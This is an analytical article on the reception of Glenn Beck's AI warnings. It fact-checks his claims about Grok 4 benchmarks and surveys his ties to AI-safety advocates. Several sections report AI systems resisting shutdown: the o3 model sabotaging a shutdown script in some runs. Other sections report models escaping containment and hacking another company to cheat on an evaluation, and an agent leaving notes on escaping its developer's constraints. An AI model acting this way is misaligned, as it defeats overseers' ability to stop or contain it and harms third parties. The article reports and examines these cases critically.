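# Criticism and reception of Glenn Beck's AI warnings

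## Who Glenn Beck is and what he says about AI

Glenn Beck (born 1964) is an American conservative broadcaster, author and media owner. He hosts The Glenn Beck Program, a three-hour weekday radio show, and founded The Blaze, a news and opinion network that carries the show on video. Since at least 2023 he has warned his audience that artificial intelligence could escape human control. He has interviewed AI researchers, signed two public statements on AI policy, drafted a constitutional amendment and built a chatbot in the character of George Washington.

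Beck started as a disc jockey on music stations in the 1980s. He turned to talk radio in Tampa in 2000, and his show went national in January 2002. He hosted a nightly program on CNN's Headline News from 2006 to 2008, then one on Fox News from January 2009 to June 2011. By September 2009, his Fox program had more viewers than the three competing cable shows combined. He left Fox to run his own network.

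The current size of his audience is hard to determine. The best available figure comes from a promotional biography, NewsRadio 1040 WHO's *The Glenn Beck Program*, which lists more than 400 stations and ranks the show third among national radio talk programs. Both claims may be old, since the show added its 400th station in June 2010 and the trade magazine Talkers ranked it third in 2009. By 2013 it had slipped to a tie for fourth. The biography doesn't give a listener count, and a figure of more than 6.5 million listeners dates from May 2008.

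Critics distrust Beck largely because of his record from his years at Fox. During Barack Obama's presidency, he promoted conspiracy theories about Obama, his administration and George Soros, the financier and donor to liberal causes. In 2016 he apologized for his part in dividing the country, but critics say he later went back on the apology. He also had an apocalyptic style long before he took up AI. He has likened himself to Howard Beale, the raging news anchor in the 1976 film *Network*, and has called himself a rodeo clown. This history helps explain why some people discount his claims about AI before examining them, but it doesn't settle whether those claims are true.

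### The terms

In a July 2025 broadcast covered by The Blaze's *The countdown to artificial superintelligence begins* (2025), Beck sorted AI into three stages. Narrow AI performs particular tasks, and Beck put the AI systems of that summer in this stage. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do any intellectual task a person can. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is far more capable than people at essentially all intellectual tasks. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, had given Beck's listeners a similar definition that April. In The Blaze's *‘Permanent dystopia’* (2025), Kokotajlo describes superintelligence as fully autonomous systems that outdo humans, and says the heads of the leading AI companies openly intend to build it.

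Beck does not keep to these definitions. In March 2026 he told his audience that AGI means a system "smarter at everything than any human is" (The Blaze, *Elon Musk dropped a bloodcurdling AI bombshell for 2026*, 2026), which is close to what most people in the field mean by superintelligence. He was discussing Elon Musk's prediction that AGI would arrive in 2026, a much stronger claim under Beck's definition than under the usual one.

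Beck also uses the terms "recursive self-improvement" and "singularity". Recursive self-improvement is when an AI system writes a better version of itself, which then writes an even better one, and so on. The singularity is the point at which this happens so fast that people can no longer predict or control what follows.

AI-safety advocates are researchers and campaigners who work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including human extinction. Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose most limits on it. "Doomer" is a dismissive label for someone who thinks AI may cause catastrophe. The term is common enough to appear in a public-radio headline, Michigan Public's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (2025). According to a photo caption below the headline, the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, signed a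 2023 statement about the "risk of extinction from AI". A speaker on The Last Invention, a podcast about AI, traces both doomers and accelerationists to the Extropians, a group of futurists from the 1980s.

### The warnings from 2023 to 2026

Beck had made much of his case by April 19, 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT. In the program covered by The Blaze's *Artificial intelligence is learning at an ALARMING rate. Are we PREPARED?* (2023), he worried that an AI system might misread an order to protect the planet and conclude that it should kill all humans. This could happen without malice if the order left out something its author took for granted. Beck also thought that a system with internet access might carry out an order to cripple the United States, while a system without it could only explain how. He argued that regulation would just give the government more power,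 so people should depend less on the technology and more on each other.

A month later he interviewed Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology and a former Google ethicist known for the Netflix film *The Social Dilemma*. The episode's description, which survives in One News Page's *Why Experts Are Suddenly Freaking OUT About AI* (2023), calls AI this generation's atom bomb. It also complains that experts such as Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had worked at Google, refused to speak to Beck. Another special with Harris covered cloned voices, AI "girlfriends" and AI's effect on elections, according to the description AIPressRoom reposted.

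Beck did interview experts later. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, discussed bioweapons and a "handoff" of control from humans to machines in The Glenn Beck Podcast's *Elon Musk Adviser*. Harris also returned. In The Blaze's *The future of AI blackmail*, he told Beck that he had been very skeptical that AI could scheme or lie until recent tests changed his mind.

In 2025 Beck responded to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who had said that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants about fifteen, and had suggested that AI could help. Beck told his listeners that AI must never be their friend. He argued that social media had made people lonely and that one of the companies responsible was now offering to sell them the cure. He said that a real friend stands by you when everyone else has left, and that he would count himself lucky to have three. An artificial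 friend, he warned, would give Meta enormous scope to manipulate the people who confided in it. His co-host, Stu Burguiere, suggested that Zuckerberg might have meant ordinary acquaintances, who are also disappearing from many people's lives. Burguiere cited a study in which Americans aged 15 to 24 spent 35 percent less time socializing than people that age had in 2003.

Beck made his most detailed argument about loss of control in a broadcast around the start of June 2025. The Blaze's *Glenn Beck warns of AI’s ‘quiet detonation’* (2025) summarizes the broadcast, and The Glenn Beck Program's *Evidence AI is REBELLING against its creators* provides the transcript. Beck starts from advice he attributes to Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, to unplug AI systems if they begin talking to each other in a language people cannot follow. Beck asks whether anyone could, since by then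 the data center might be running defense systems, factories or the stock market. Once recursive self-improvement starts, which he put at most a year away, he says nobody will understand what they are unplugging or what would happen if they did. He adds that the machine could resist, citing a news story about OpenAI's o3 model, which had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in a test.

These obstacles are separate. Dependence alone can make a system hard to switch off, even if the system has no goals and doesn't resist, whereas resistance requires much more of the system.

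In July Beck called Grok 4, a model from Musk's company xAI, perhaps one of the last steps to AGI. In October he signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for prohibiting superintelligence until it is widely judged safe and the public supports it. Someone has to enforce a prohibition, so he had moved some distance from his 2023 view that regulation was no answer.

On December 29, 2025, Beck published a proposed constitutional amendment titled "Prohibition on Artificial Personhood". The Blaze's *18 months to dystopia* (2025) prints the full text. Under the amendment, no AI system could count as a person in federal or state law, whatever its capabilities, and none could hold civil rights, sue or be sued. Corporations and trusts would keep their legal personhood, since humans create them. Congress and the states could pass laws to enforce the amendment, and its last clause protects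 the use of AI in commerce, science, education, defense and other lawful purposes.

Beck expects AI companies to campaign for machine rights because nobody could legally shut down a machine that had them. He says such a machine could also vote. The amendment would address that legal problem but not the practical obstacles he had described in June, and The Blaze's article concedes that it does not address the merging of people with machines. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review, discusses similar laws against AI personhood in Idaho and Utah. Tammy Nichols, an Idaho legislator, defended her state's law as a protection for human rights and individual accountability, reasoning that is close to Beck's.

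In March 2026, Beck said he expected AI to displace factory workers, then truck drivers, coders, accountants and analysts. He feared that the public would accept a universal basic income, an unconditional payment to everyone, because nobody had offered an alternative. He called the idea a modern version of bread and circuses and preferred the negative income tax associated with the economist Milton Friedman. Under that scheme, the government would top up the income of anyone below a threshold and withdraw the money gradually as earnings rose, so that extra work would still pay. It would replace food stamps, housing subsidies and other programs. The two policies are more alike than Beck's language suggests, since both guarantee a minimum income. They differ in who receives the money and what happens to the rest of the welfare state.

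His message to young people that June was gentler. In The Blaze's *Glenn Beck to young Americans* (2026), he acknowledges that life is hard but calls hopelessness "a product" sold by people who profit from panic. He says AI may have all the answers but has no reason to get out of bed, and that young people should not trade away their own.

Less than six weeks later, on August 4, his network, The Blaze, ran *Glenn Beck’s URGENT warning* (2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had said with delight on a podcast that humanity was now in the singularity. Beck agreed that "We are there," but did not share Altman's delight. He compared the singularity to the point near a black hole past which a ship can no longer reverse its engines. (Physicists call that boundary the event horizon; the singularity lies inside it.) Yet his advice assumed that people still had choices. Beck said the United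 States should keep China from controlling the outcome, and towns should refuse new data centers unless the developers offered a great deal in return, such as ending property tax or paying 20 percent of everyone's electricity.

### Three different fears

Beck has three fears about AI that critics often treat as one: machines that nobody controls, people and institutions that use AI to control others, and a loss of human purpose. He distinguished the first two in a May 2026 interview with Allie Beth Stuckey, another host on his network. In The Blaze's *Glenn Beck* (2026), he says that today's technology would have been horrendous in Hitler's hands, a danger that depends on who uses it. He compares superintelligence to an alien life form, possibly a hostile one, that nobody could control, saying "Everything we would do is a baby gate."

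Beck fears both that a superior machine will take control and that people will give it away. When he urged listeners to sign the October 2025 statement, in *Is Silicon Valley creating our cyborg replacements?!*, he said that AI was nothing to fear as long as "it is a tool and you are the master". He then predicted that many people would let their brains go soft and leave their decisions to it. He ranked the two dangers in a later broadcast of The Glenn Beck Program on AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks for a user. He said the greatest danger today, "maybe not tomorrow", is that people will fall asleep before the machines wake up.

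Beck's fear of concentrated power does not depend on AI becoming superintelligent. It explains his attack on AI friends and much of his commentary on Stargate, the data-center project to which OpenAI, SoftBank and others pledged $100 billion up front. On The Glenn Beck Program he called AI "the ultimate jailer" and said the real winners would be the companies that control it. He distrusts governments at least as much. When Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June 2026 that the public take a 50 percent stake in the biggest AI companies, Beck called the proposal Sanders's worst idea ever, according to The Blaze's *Bernie Sanders drops radical new AI plan*.

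This makes his position on superintelligence awkward, because if it must be stopped, governments are the obvious ones to stop it, and he does not want them to have more power over AI. When Stuckey pressed him on how anyone could prevent it, he relayed the view of an unnamed contact in the technology industry. The contact expected governments to forbid superintelligence as it came closer and thought that states such as Russia and China might start killing developers who refused to comply.

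Beck also has a religious concern about AI. He joined the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints in 1999, and in the April 2023 program he said that people bent over their phones looked as if they were praying. He goes further in the June 2025 broadcast, saying that humans have denied their creator and that their own creation may deny them. He says AI can imitate a person's words and art, but it "cannot love" and "cannot repent". His message to young Americans makes much the same point with less theology. A perfectly safe and obedient AI would not resolve this concern, because it is about what people are for. For the same reason, a failed forecast would not count against it, as it would against his claims about when machines will start to improve themselves.

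Three groups have responded to Beck on AI. The first is journalists and media critics, including The New Republic, which published *The Reason Why Glenn Beck Made a Weird AI George Washington*. The second is AI-safety advocates, including Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind both statements Beck signed. The third is opponents of AI regulation, some of them accelerationists. Few people in any of these groups have directly addressed his arguments about superintelligence.

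## How accurate his claims about AI systems are

Beck usually ties his warnings to a recent event, such as a product launch, an experiment or a security breach. His account of the event can be checked, even if his larger argument is hard to test. Three of his broadcasts, from June 2025, July 2025 and July 2026, deal with particular AI systems whose developers or testers published their own accounts. Most of Beck's critics have not compared his claims with those accounts, so the judgments below come from critics only where one is named.

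### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025. Three days later The Blaze published Beck's reaction, including his claim that the model scored "100% on any test for any field". The company's own results contradict him. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) gives a score of 61.9 percent on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and even that belongs to Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version that runs several agents at once and compares their answers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, collected more scores in *Grok 4 Various Things*. The table shows the best figure he or xAI gives for each full test. (On the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam, Grok 4 Heavy reached 50.7 percent.)

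| Test | What it covers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | High-school competition mathematics | 100% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 88.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 79.4% |
| USAMO 2025 | Olympiad proofs | 61.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in more than 100 disciplines | 44.4% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 15.9% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 12–14% |

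Grok 4's one perfect score came in a setting with a programming tool. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* argues that xAI should not have included that setting, since competitors take the contest by hand. The 44.4 percent is also higher than the ordinary model's scores, which were 25.4 percent on its own and 38.6 percent with tools such as web search, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. Grok 4 also did not beat every rival. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that it came fourth on HumanEval, a coding test, when the independent firm Artificial Analysis ran it.

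Beck probably didn't invent the 100 percent figure. At the launch, Musk claimed perfect SAT scores and near-perfect results in every subject on the GRE, the exam for applicants to graduate school. He also wrote that Grok 4 almost never got math or physics exam questions wrong unless they were skillfully designed to trip it up. Beck's claim is stronger than either of Musk's, which were already generous. Mowshowitz thought xAI had trained the model so heavily on exam-style questions that its scores overstated how useful it was.

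Beck's other number, 16.2 percent on ARC-AGI, is essentially right. The Decoder's *Musk unveils Grok 4 as xAI’s new AI model* gives the same figure, and xAI's announcement gives 15.9 percent. The ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the test, confirmed the result on puzzles that xAI had no access to. But The Blaze doesn't mention that the figure comes from ARC-AGI-2, a version the foundation released in March 2025. On the easier ARC-AGI-1, Grok 4 scored about 68 percent, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. Without the version labels, a reader could draw opposite conclusions from the two scores.

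Each ARC puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after some change. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Specialist knowledge is no help. The puzzles rely on basic ideas that, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), children typically acquire before the age of four. At least two people had solved every ARC-AGI-2 task within two attempts, the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, wrote in a launch statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. (This doesn't mean that any one person could solve them all.)

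The Blaze describes ARC-AGI as a measure of how close a system is to AGI. Kamradt describes it more narrowly, as a test that exposes gaps by using tasks that are fairly easy for people and hard for AI. A low score therefore shows that a system lacks some ability, but a system could score high and still lack others. Grok 4 failed about five puzzles in six. Taken at face value, that result is evidence that AGI was still some way off, and it also refutes Beck's claim, made in the same broadcast, of 100 percent on any test.

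The rate of improvement is a better argument for Beck's alarm. The previous best commercial model had scored about 8.6 percent, and ARC Prize treated anything under 10 percent as noise. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, ARC Prize said Grok 4 was showing "non-zero levels of fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to learn a new skill on the spot. Grok 4 was a real step, but that doesn't show it was "one of the last steps to AGI", as Beck suggested, because nobody knew how many steps remained. A month earlier, ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* had concluded that AGI still needed new ideas, and ARC Prize repeated this after its 2025 contest.

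Later scores support this. By December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2. In August 2026, ARC Prize reported in *Grok 4.6* (2026) that xAI's newer model scored 67.1 percent on the same test, about four times Grok 4's score, but 2.11 percent on the next version, ARC-AGI-3.

### His forecasts and Musk's

The Blaze's article mixes Beck's predictions with Musk's. It credits Musk with saying that Grok 4 would drive breakthroughs in materials within six months and uncover new physical laws by 2027. Beck endorsed these predictions, saying "These are not fantasies." In Scientific American's report, Musk was more tentative, saying that Grok might discover new technologies later in 2025 and possibly "new physics" by the end of 2026. According to The Decoder, Musk also admitted that the model sometimes lacked common sense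 and hadn't discovered anything yet. The Blaze's account of the broadcast includes neither admission.

The six months ended in January 2026 with no known materials breakthrough from Grok 4. Musk's deadline for new physics is a few weeks away, and Grok 4 is not known to have discovered a new physical law either. AI has made important discoveries since then, mainly in mathematics and with other companies' models. Musk was right to expect discoveries from AI, but so far he has been wrong about which system and which field.

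Beck's own forecasts are harder to assess. In July 2025 he said this was "the last year that we have before things get really weird", but he never said what would count as weird, so almost any striking event could have proved him right. Almost exactly a year later, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked another company, which many people would call weird. He also based the forecast on the ARC-AGI score, which couldn't support it.

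In June 2025, Beck predicted that recursive self-improvement would start by June 2026. He credited Eric Schmidt with the view that it was coming very soon, but the deadline appears to be Beck's own. He was too early, but the trend he pointed to is real. By December 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research. People still directed that research, though, and no laboratory had reported a system that builds its own successors unaided, which is what Beck described.

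Beck also predicted in the summer of 2025 that AI agents would spread the way the iPhone did. In The Blaze's *Your digital butler is coming*, he wrongly says of the phone that within 18 months "everybody had one". Nearly a year and a half later, companies sell agents that book travel and make purchases, much as he described, but most people don't have one. His claim that superintelligence could follow AGI "overnight" remains untested because people don't agree that AGI has arrived.

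### The hearing record

The Blaze's article on Grok 4 reached Congress within a week. On July 16, 2025, a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on criminals' use of AI, mostly about deepfakes, fraud and the sexual exploitation of children. *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Exploitation* (2025), the House Judiciary Committee's transcript of the hearing, lists the article among the material submitted for the record and shows that the chair, Arizona Republican Andy Biggs, submitted it. He gave no reason, and nobody at the hearing mentioned Beck or The Blaze aloud.

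In his last question, Biggs brought up Musk's announcement of Grok 4, said that artificial superintelligence might arrive before 2030, and asked how long it would be before an algorithm, rather than a person, decided whether police had probable cause for a warrant. Andrew Bowne, who teaches AI law at George Washington University, answered that AGI and superintelligence were "still theoretical and not a foregone conclusion". He was more concerned about AI agents, which were already making decisions faster than people could follow.

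Biggs may have wanted the article as background for that question, but the transcript doesn't establish this. The submission shows that Beck's account reached a lawmaker interested in the subject, but it doesn't mean that the subcommittee checked or endorsed the article. Members routinely add material to hearing records, and the senior Democrat, Lucy McBath, added a Politico article and a letter from the advocacy group Public Citizen to this one.

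### The shutdown test

Beck's June 2025 broadcast relied on an experiment by Palisade Research, a firm that studies dangerous AI capabilities. TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* describes the design. Palisade gave each model a series of basic math problems. After the third, a message warned that the machine would shut down when the model asked for the next one. Palisade also gave the model an explicit instruction for that case: "please allow yourself to be shut down."

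OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs. Two other OpenAI models also did so, codex-mini in 12 runs and o4-mini in 1. Models from Anthropic, Google and xAI allowed the shutdown every time. Resistance was more common when Palisade left out the instruction to allow the shutdown, but those runs are harder to interpret, because a model told only to solve problems might treat the shutdown as one more obstacle. The 7 runs are more troubling because o3 had been told to allow the shutdown.

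The newspaper report that Beck read to his audience correctly said that o3 had resisted being shut down. But he didn't mention that o3 complied in 93 of 100 runs or that other companies' models always complied, so his listeners could easily have concluded that o3 resisted every time. Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down* gave a better sense of the frequency by reporting that the models "occasionally" resisted.

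The segment's promotion and coverage made stronger claims than the broadcast. The Glenn Beck Program posted it as "Evidence AI is REBELLING against its creators", although the description below that headline asks only whether the model is rebelling. The Blaze wrote that AI was "developing a seeming mind of its own", a claim that depends heavily on the word "seeming". Palisade's explanation was more mundane. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 model defied shutdown commands in autonomy test* summarizes it as training that rewarded creativity over compliance. On this account, o3 had learned to get around obstacles and treated the shutdown as one of them, which doesn't require resentment of its makers or a desire to survive.

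Beck himself proposed a stricter standard in another broadcast of The Glenn Beck Program, where he told listeners, "Don't mistake output for agency." He said they would recognize an AI awakening by what a system does, especially when the system loses something by doing it. The o3 result doesn't meet that standard, since the sabotage let the model continue its math problems with no apparent loss.

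Still, "rebelling" is wrong about the cause more than about the danger. If a powerful system disables its off switch, the people trying to stop it have a problem whether it acted from resentment or from a habit it picked up in training. How far the result generalizes matters more than the motive. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a philosophy paper, accepts that some leading systems may already resist shutdown in some situations. It also points out that, in a fuller set of Palisade's experiments, most of the results from twelve other models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Whether future systems would resist when the outcome could be an existential catastrophe is a separate question in the paper. Beck went in a few sentences from saying that systems already resist shutdown to something close to the claim about catastrophe, when he suggested that our creation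 might kill its creator.

### The escape from OpenAI's test

On July 23, 2026, Beck discussed what the summary of The Glenn Beck Program's *Best of the Program* (2026) calls "terrifying stories of AI systems escaping containment". According to the summary, these stories raise doubts about our ability to control AGI. The summary is too short to show how Beck told the stories, but both claims can be compared with what was public that day.

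A week earlier, on July 16, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had announced that an autonomous cyberattack had hit its systems. On July 21 OpenAI said its own models were responsible. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describing "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models". The AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the models had escaped containment in an attempt to cheat on a test. According to WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, they included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable model still in internal testing.

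Beck's phrase "escaping containment" was accurate. The plural "systems" fits too, since more than one model took part, but OpenAI's disclosure concerned a single incident. Anthropic began disclosing its own cases on July 30, a week after Beck's broadcast, so they can't count as support for what he said. CSIS's *Three More AI Hacking Incidents, and a Push to 'Pace the Frontier'* discusses the first three, which the AI Safety Newsletter describes, like OpenAI's, as models escaping internal testing.

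Experts disagreed about what the OpenAI incident showed. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told WNYC that it showed the highest level of autonomy seen in a language model's cyber operations. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told Amanpour and Company that "machines going rogue" was the wrong story and a distraction from the real problem. She was criticizing the news coverage, not Beck, but her objection applies to anyone who treats the incident as a revolt. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and they hacked the wrong target to do well on the test.

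But Beck's conclusion about AGI doesn't depend on a revolt. OpenAI failed to contain systems that it was deliberately testing for dangerous abilities, which is a good reason to doubt that it could contain more capable ones. The claim that control is "in question" is also modest by his standards. Later evidence better fits his usual tone. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* relays a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's internal constraints.

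### Where the errors come from

Of the claims checked here, only "100% on any test" is plainly false. More often, Beck cites a real result but leaves out its conditions. He gives an ARC-AGI score without the version number, describes o3's sabotage without the 93 runs in which it complied, and presents as fact a claim about Grok 4 that Musk qualified with "possibly". This problem is worst in his forecasts, where he gives dates that the evidence can't support. He is more reliable on whether people can keep control of AI, and one writer on the forum LessWrong has praised his technical grasp of that subject.

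Some of the exaggeration in Beck's claims came from other people. He distrusts AI companies, but he largely took Musk's word about Grok 4, which Musk was selling. Musk wanted to show that Grok 4 was extraordinarily capable, and Beck's warning depended on that being true, so neither had much reason to dwell on the puzzles it failed. Beck now has his own AI product, George AI, and has made the similarly absolute claim that it does not hallucinate, or make things up.

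## AI-safety advocates, their opponents and Beck

In 2023 a writer on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI-safety advocates, proposed that Eliezer Yudkowsky go on Beck's show. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on superintelligence. The writer argued that no other popular mainstream host took the subject seriously. Beck had made two hour-long segments on it in a month, cited Yudkowsky, and talked about human extinction without hedging. Many of his listeners were retirees, who vote and write to Congress. Beck was also looking for guests, and said that people such as Hinton had turned him down for political reasons. The writer thought an email from MIRI might be enough to get Yudkowsky on the show.

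Beck had known about these ideas for longer than the post suggests. His 2012 book *Cowards* ends with a chapter on "the coming intelligence explosion". An older LessWrong thread, *Glenn Beck discusses the Singularity, cites SI researchers*, includes an excerpt in which Beck asks readers to imagine showing an iPhone to scientists in England in 1678. ("SI" is the Singularity Institute, now MIRI.) Some forum members were delighted, and one joked that Beck might be a member. Another complained that Beck wanted to use the singularity to support intelligent design, the view that a creator designed living things.

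### The fear of polarization

The main objection to the 2023 proposal was that it would polarize AI safety, attaching the issue to one political party and leading the other to reject it. One commenter guessed that an appearance would be "quite harmful in expectation" because it would make AI safety look like a conservative cause. Others did not want to lose the support of progressives, who they believed dominate most American institutions. Another commenter argued that advocates need the government to restrain a powerful industry, that only the left could do this, and that any support from the right would reduce support from the left. A milder suggestion was that experts talk to Beck privately, since he was covering the subject anyway.

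Supporters replied that people promote their ideas on conservative shows all the time and that liberals don't mind, because they don't watch. Some thought staying away was the bigger risk, because advocates would polarize the issue themselves if they spoke only on neutral or liberal programs.

In July 2025 another user asked the commenter who had called the idea harmful whether they still thought so. The user said Republican support had become more valuable because AI safety now looked more likely to become a liberal or anti-Trump cause. The commenter, who had already acted on the idea by then, replied, "Nope! I think it's great now," and added, "I was probably wrong two years ago."

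Yudkowsky is not known to have appeared on Beck's show. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, appeared on another conservative program, The American Compass Podcast, in the episode *Is AI Really Going to Kill Us All?*, where a skeptical host questioned their claim that superintelligence would lead to human extinction. In September 2026, Sean Hannity interviewed Soares in The Sean Hannity Show's *The AI Point of No Return* (2026) and Daniel Kokotajlo in *Best of Hannity* (2026). Beck was no longer the only major conservative host willing to interview AI-safety advocates, although there is no evidence that Hannity was following his example.

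So far, progressives have not abandoned the issue over Beck's involvement, as the commenter in 2023 feared they would, and two of them proposed the most prominent bill to ban superintelligence. But the field has become polarized in another way. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, blames the money flowing to the opposing camps. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, she says policymakers now either embrace AI safety or push back against it. That division does not follow party lines neatly, since the Trump administration is on one side and Beck and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, are on the other.

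### What the guests told him

An April 2025 interview with Kokotajlo let Beck cite a former employee of OpenAI, one of the companies he was warning about. Kokotajlo said he had expected OpenAI to work hard on controlling systems smarter than people, and that he quit after seeing little or no effort. According to The Blaze, he also told Beck that many people at the leading companies had understood early on that superintelligence "could literally kill everyone".

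Max Tegmark's interview later that year was more about remedies. Beck asked him how anyone could stop companies with so much money. In Blaze Media's *Max Tegmark tells Glenn Beck how we halt the AI overlords*, Tegmark starts by rejecting the idea that superintelligence is inevitable, which he calls the companies' favorite psychological trick. He points to human cloning, which is technically feasible but nobody does because people decided it was too dangerous and stigmatized it. The comparison is weakened by the fact that cloning people never promised investors anything like the profits they expect from AI, so it was much easier to stop through stigma alone.

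Tegmark also called for regulation, which Beck had dismissed in 2023 as a way to give the government more power. He made the case in terms a conservative might accept, saying that drug companies have to meet safety standards and that exempting AI companies would be "corporate welfare". Beck did not argue, at least in Blaze Media's account. He had already signed FLI's statement, and he urged his listeners to do the same.

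Some guests have also made Beck's coverage more careful. In February 2026 he talked to Harlan Stewart about Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another. Beck read out an agent's post about whether it was having experiences or simulating them. According to the transcript from The Glenn Beck Program, Stewart said he didn't know whether such systems were conscious but guessed that they weren't. He added that human prompts had probably shaped some of the most alarming posts, and he worried that people who learned this would stop taking AI scheming seriously. When Beck asked how the next two years would go, Stewart declined to give a date for superhuman systems, saying they might be one or two years away, or ten.

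Like Beck eight months earlier, Stewart described Palisade's shutdown test without mentioning that the model had complied in most runs.

### The two statements

FLI released the Statement on Superintelligence on October 22, 2025, though its website now shows a date in March 2026. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". It doesn't specify who would enforce the prohibition or how to measure either condition. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher who signed it, said it was a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense.

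FLI published a national poll at the same time. According to its press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), 73 percent of Americans wanted robust regulation, 64 percent opposed developing superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported unregulated development. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* breaks down the 64 percent. It consists of 30 percent who never want superhuman AI and 34 percent who would accept it once someone had confirmed that it was safe. (FLI is a donor to Transformer's publisher, as the article discloses.)

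Tegmark overstated what the 5 percent figure shows. In the press release he says that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", and he gave Beck's audience a similar figure. But people who reject unregulated development might still want a regulated race, and others may have had no opinion. The 64 percent figure is a better measure of support for what Beck signed, and nearly half of that group wants something stricter.

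Beck's name helped FLI show that the signatories came from across the political spectrum. The subheading of the press release lists "leading media voices Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck" alongside AI pioneers Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Barack Obama's national security adviser, Susan Rice. The release quotes more than ten signatories, but not Beck. Dastin's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban*, published by Reuters, gives him even more prominence, naming him and Bannon in its opening sentence, ahead of the scientists. It says that support from figures like Bannon may reflect growing unease about AI on the populist right. Neither man had responded to a request for comment. Transformer also presents the statement as evidence of concern on the religious right, but its main example is Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early Trump supporter.

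Beck's signature is good evidence that worry about superintelligence isn't confined to the left or to Silicon Valley, but it doesn't help much in judging whether the worry is correct. Neither FLI nor the reporters discussed his reasons for signing.

The Pro-Human AI Declaration followed on March 4, 2026. Tegmark had helped build the coalition behind it, and in January about 90 political and civic leaders met at a hotel in New Orleans to work on the text. The declaration covers much more than superintelligence, and its principles include keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable. Beck and Bannon signed, and so did the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, and Progressive Democrats of America.

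The Philadelphia Inquirer cautions that these new allies don't necessarily share the AI-safety movement's most extreme fears. This is fair for a union mainly worried about jobs, but it fits Beck badly, since he told his listeners that losing control of the technology would be "the end of humanity".

### The charge that advocates used him

The journalist Jordan Schachtel gives the most direct criticism of Beck's place in this coalition. His article in The Dossier, *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, criticizes Humans First, a group that campaigns for AI legislation and presents itself as a nonpartisan grassroots movement. Schachtel reports that two employees of the Center for AI Safety incorporated the group. The center has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropy of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Schachtel calls the center an effective altruist organization.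 Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, and it has funded much AI-safety work. In his view, effective altruists knew that conservatives distrusted them, so they recruited conservatives to front their campaign. One was Joe Allen, a correspondent for Bannon's *War Room*, who became a co-founder of Humans First.

Schachtel treats Beck more gently. He accepts that Beck's skepticism may well be genuine, that it draws on years of commentary about Silicon Valley's power, and that Beck reached his conclusions "through a distinctly conservative and biblical lens". He writes that the people who built the coalition "didn't build these views. They harvested them." He also notes that Beck, unlike Bannon, has not promoted Humans First. At least one reader was harsher, commenting "shame on Beck for falling for this trap".

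Beck's history supports the first half of the "harvested" claim, since he was writing about an intelligence explosion more than a decade before the declaration. The second half makes him sound more passive than he was, because in 2023 he was asking for interviews while the advocates hesitated. The article's introduction also mixes up two organizations. It suggests that Beck signed the founding document of Humans First, but the document is the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which came out of meetings that involved FLI.

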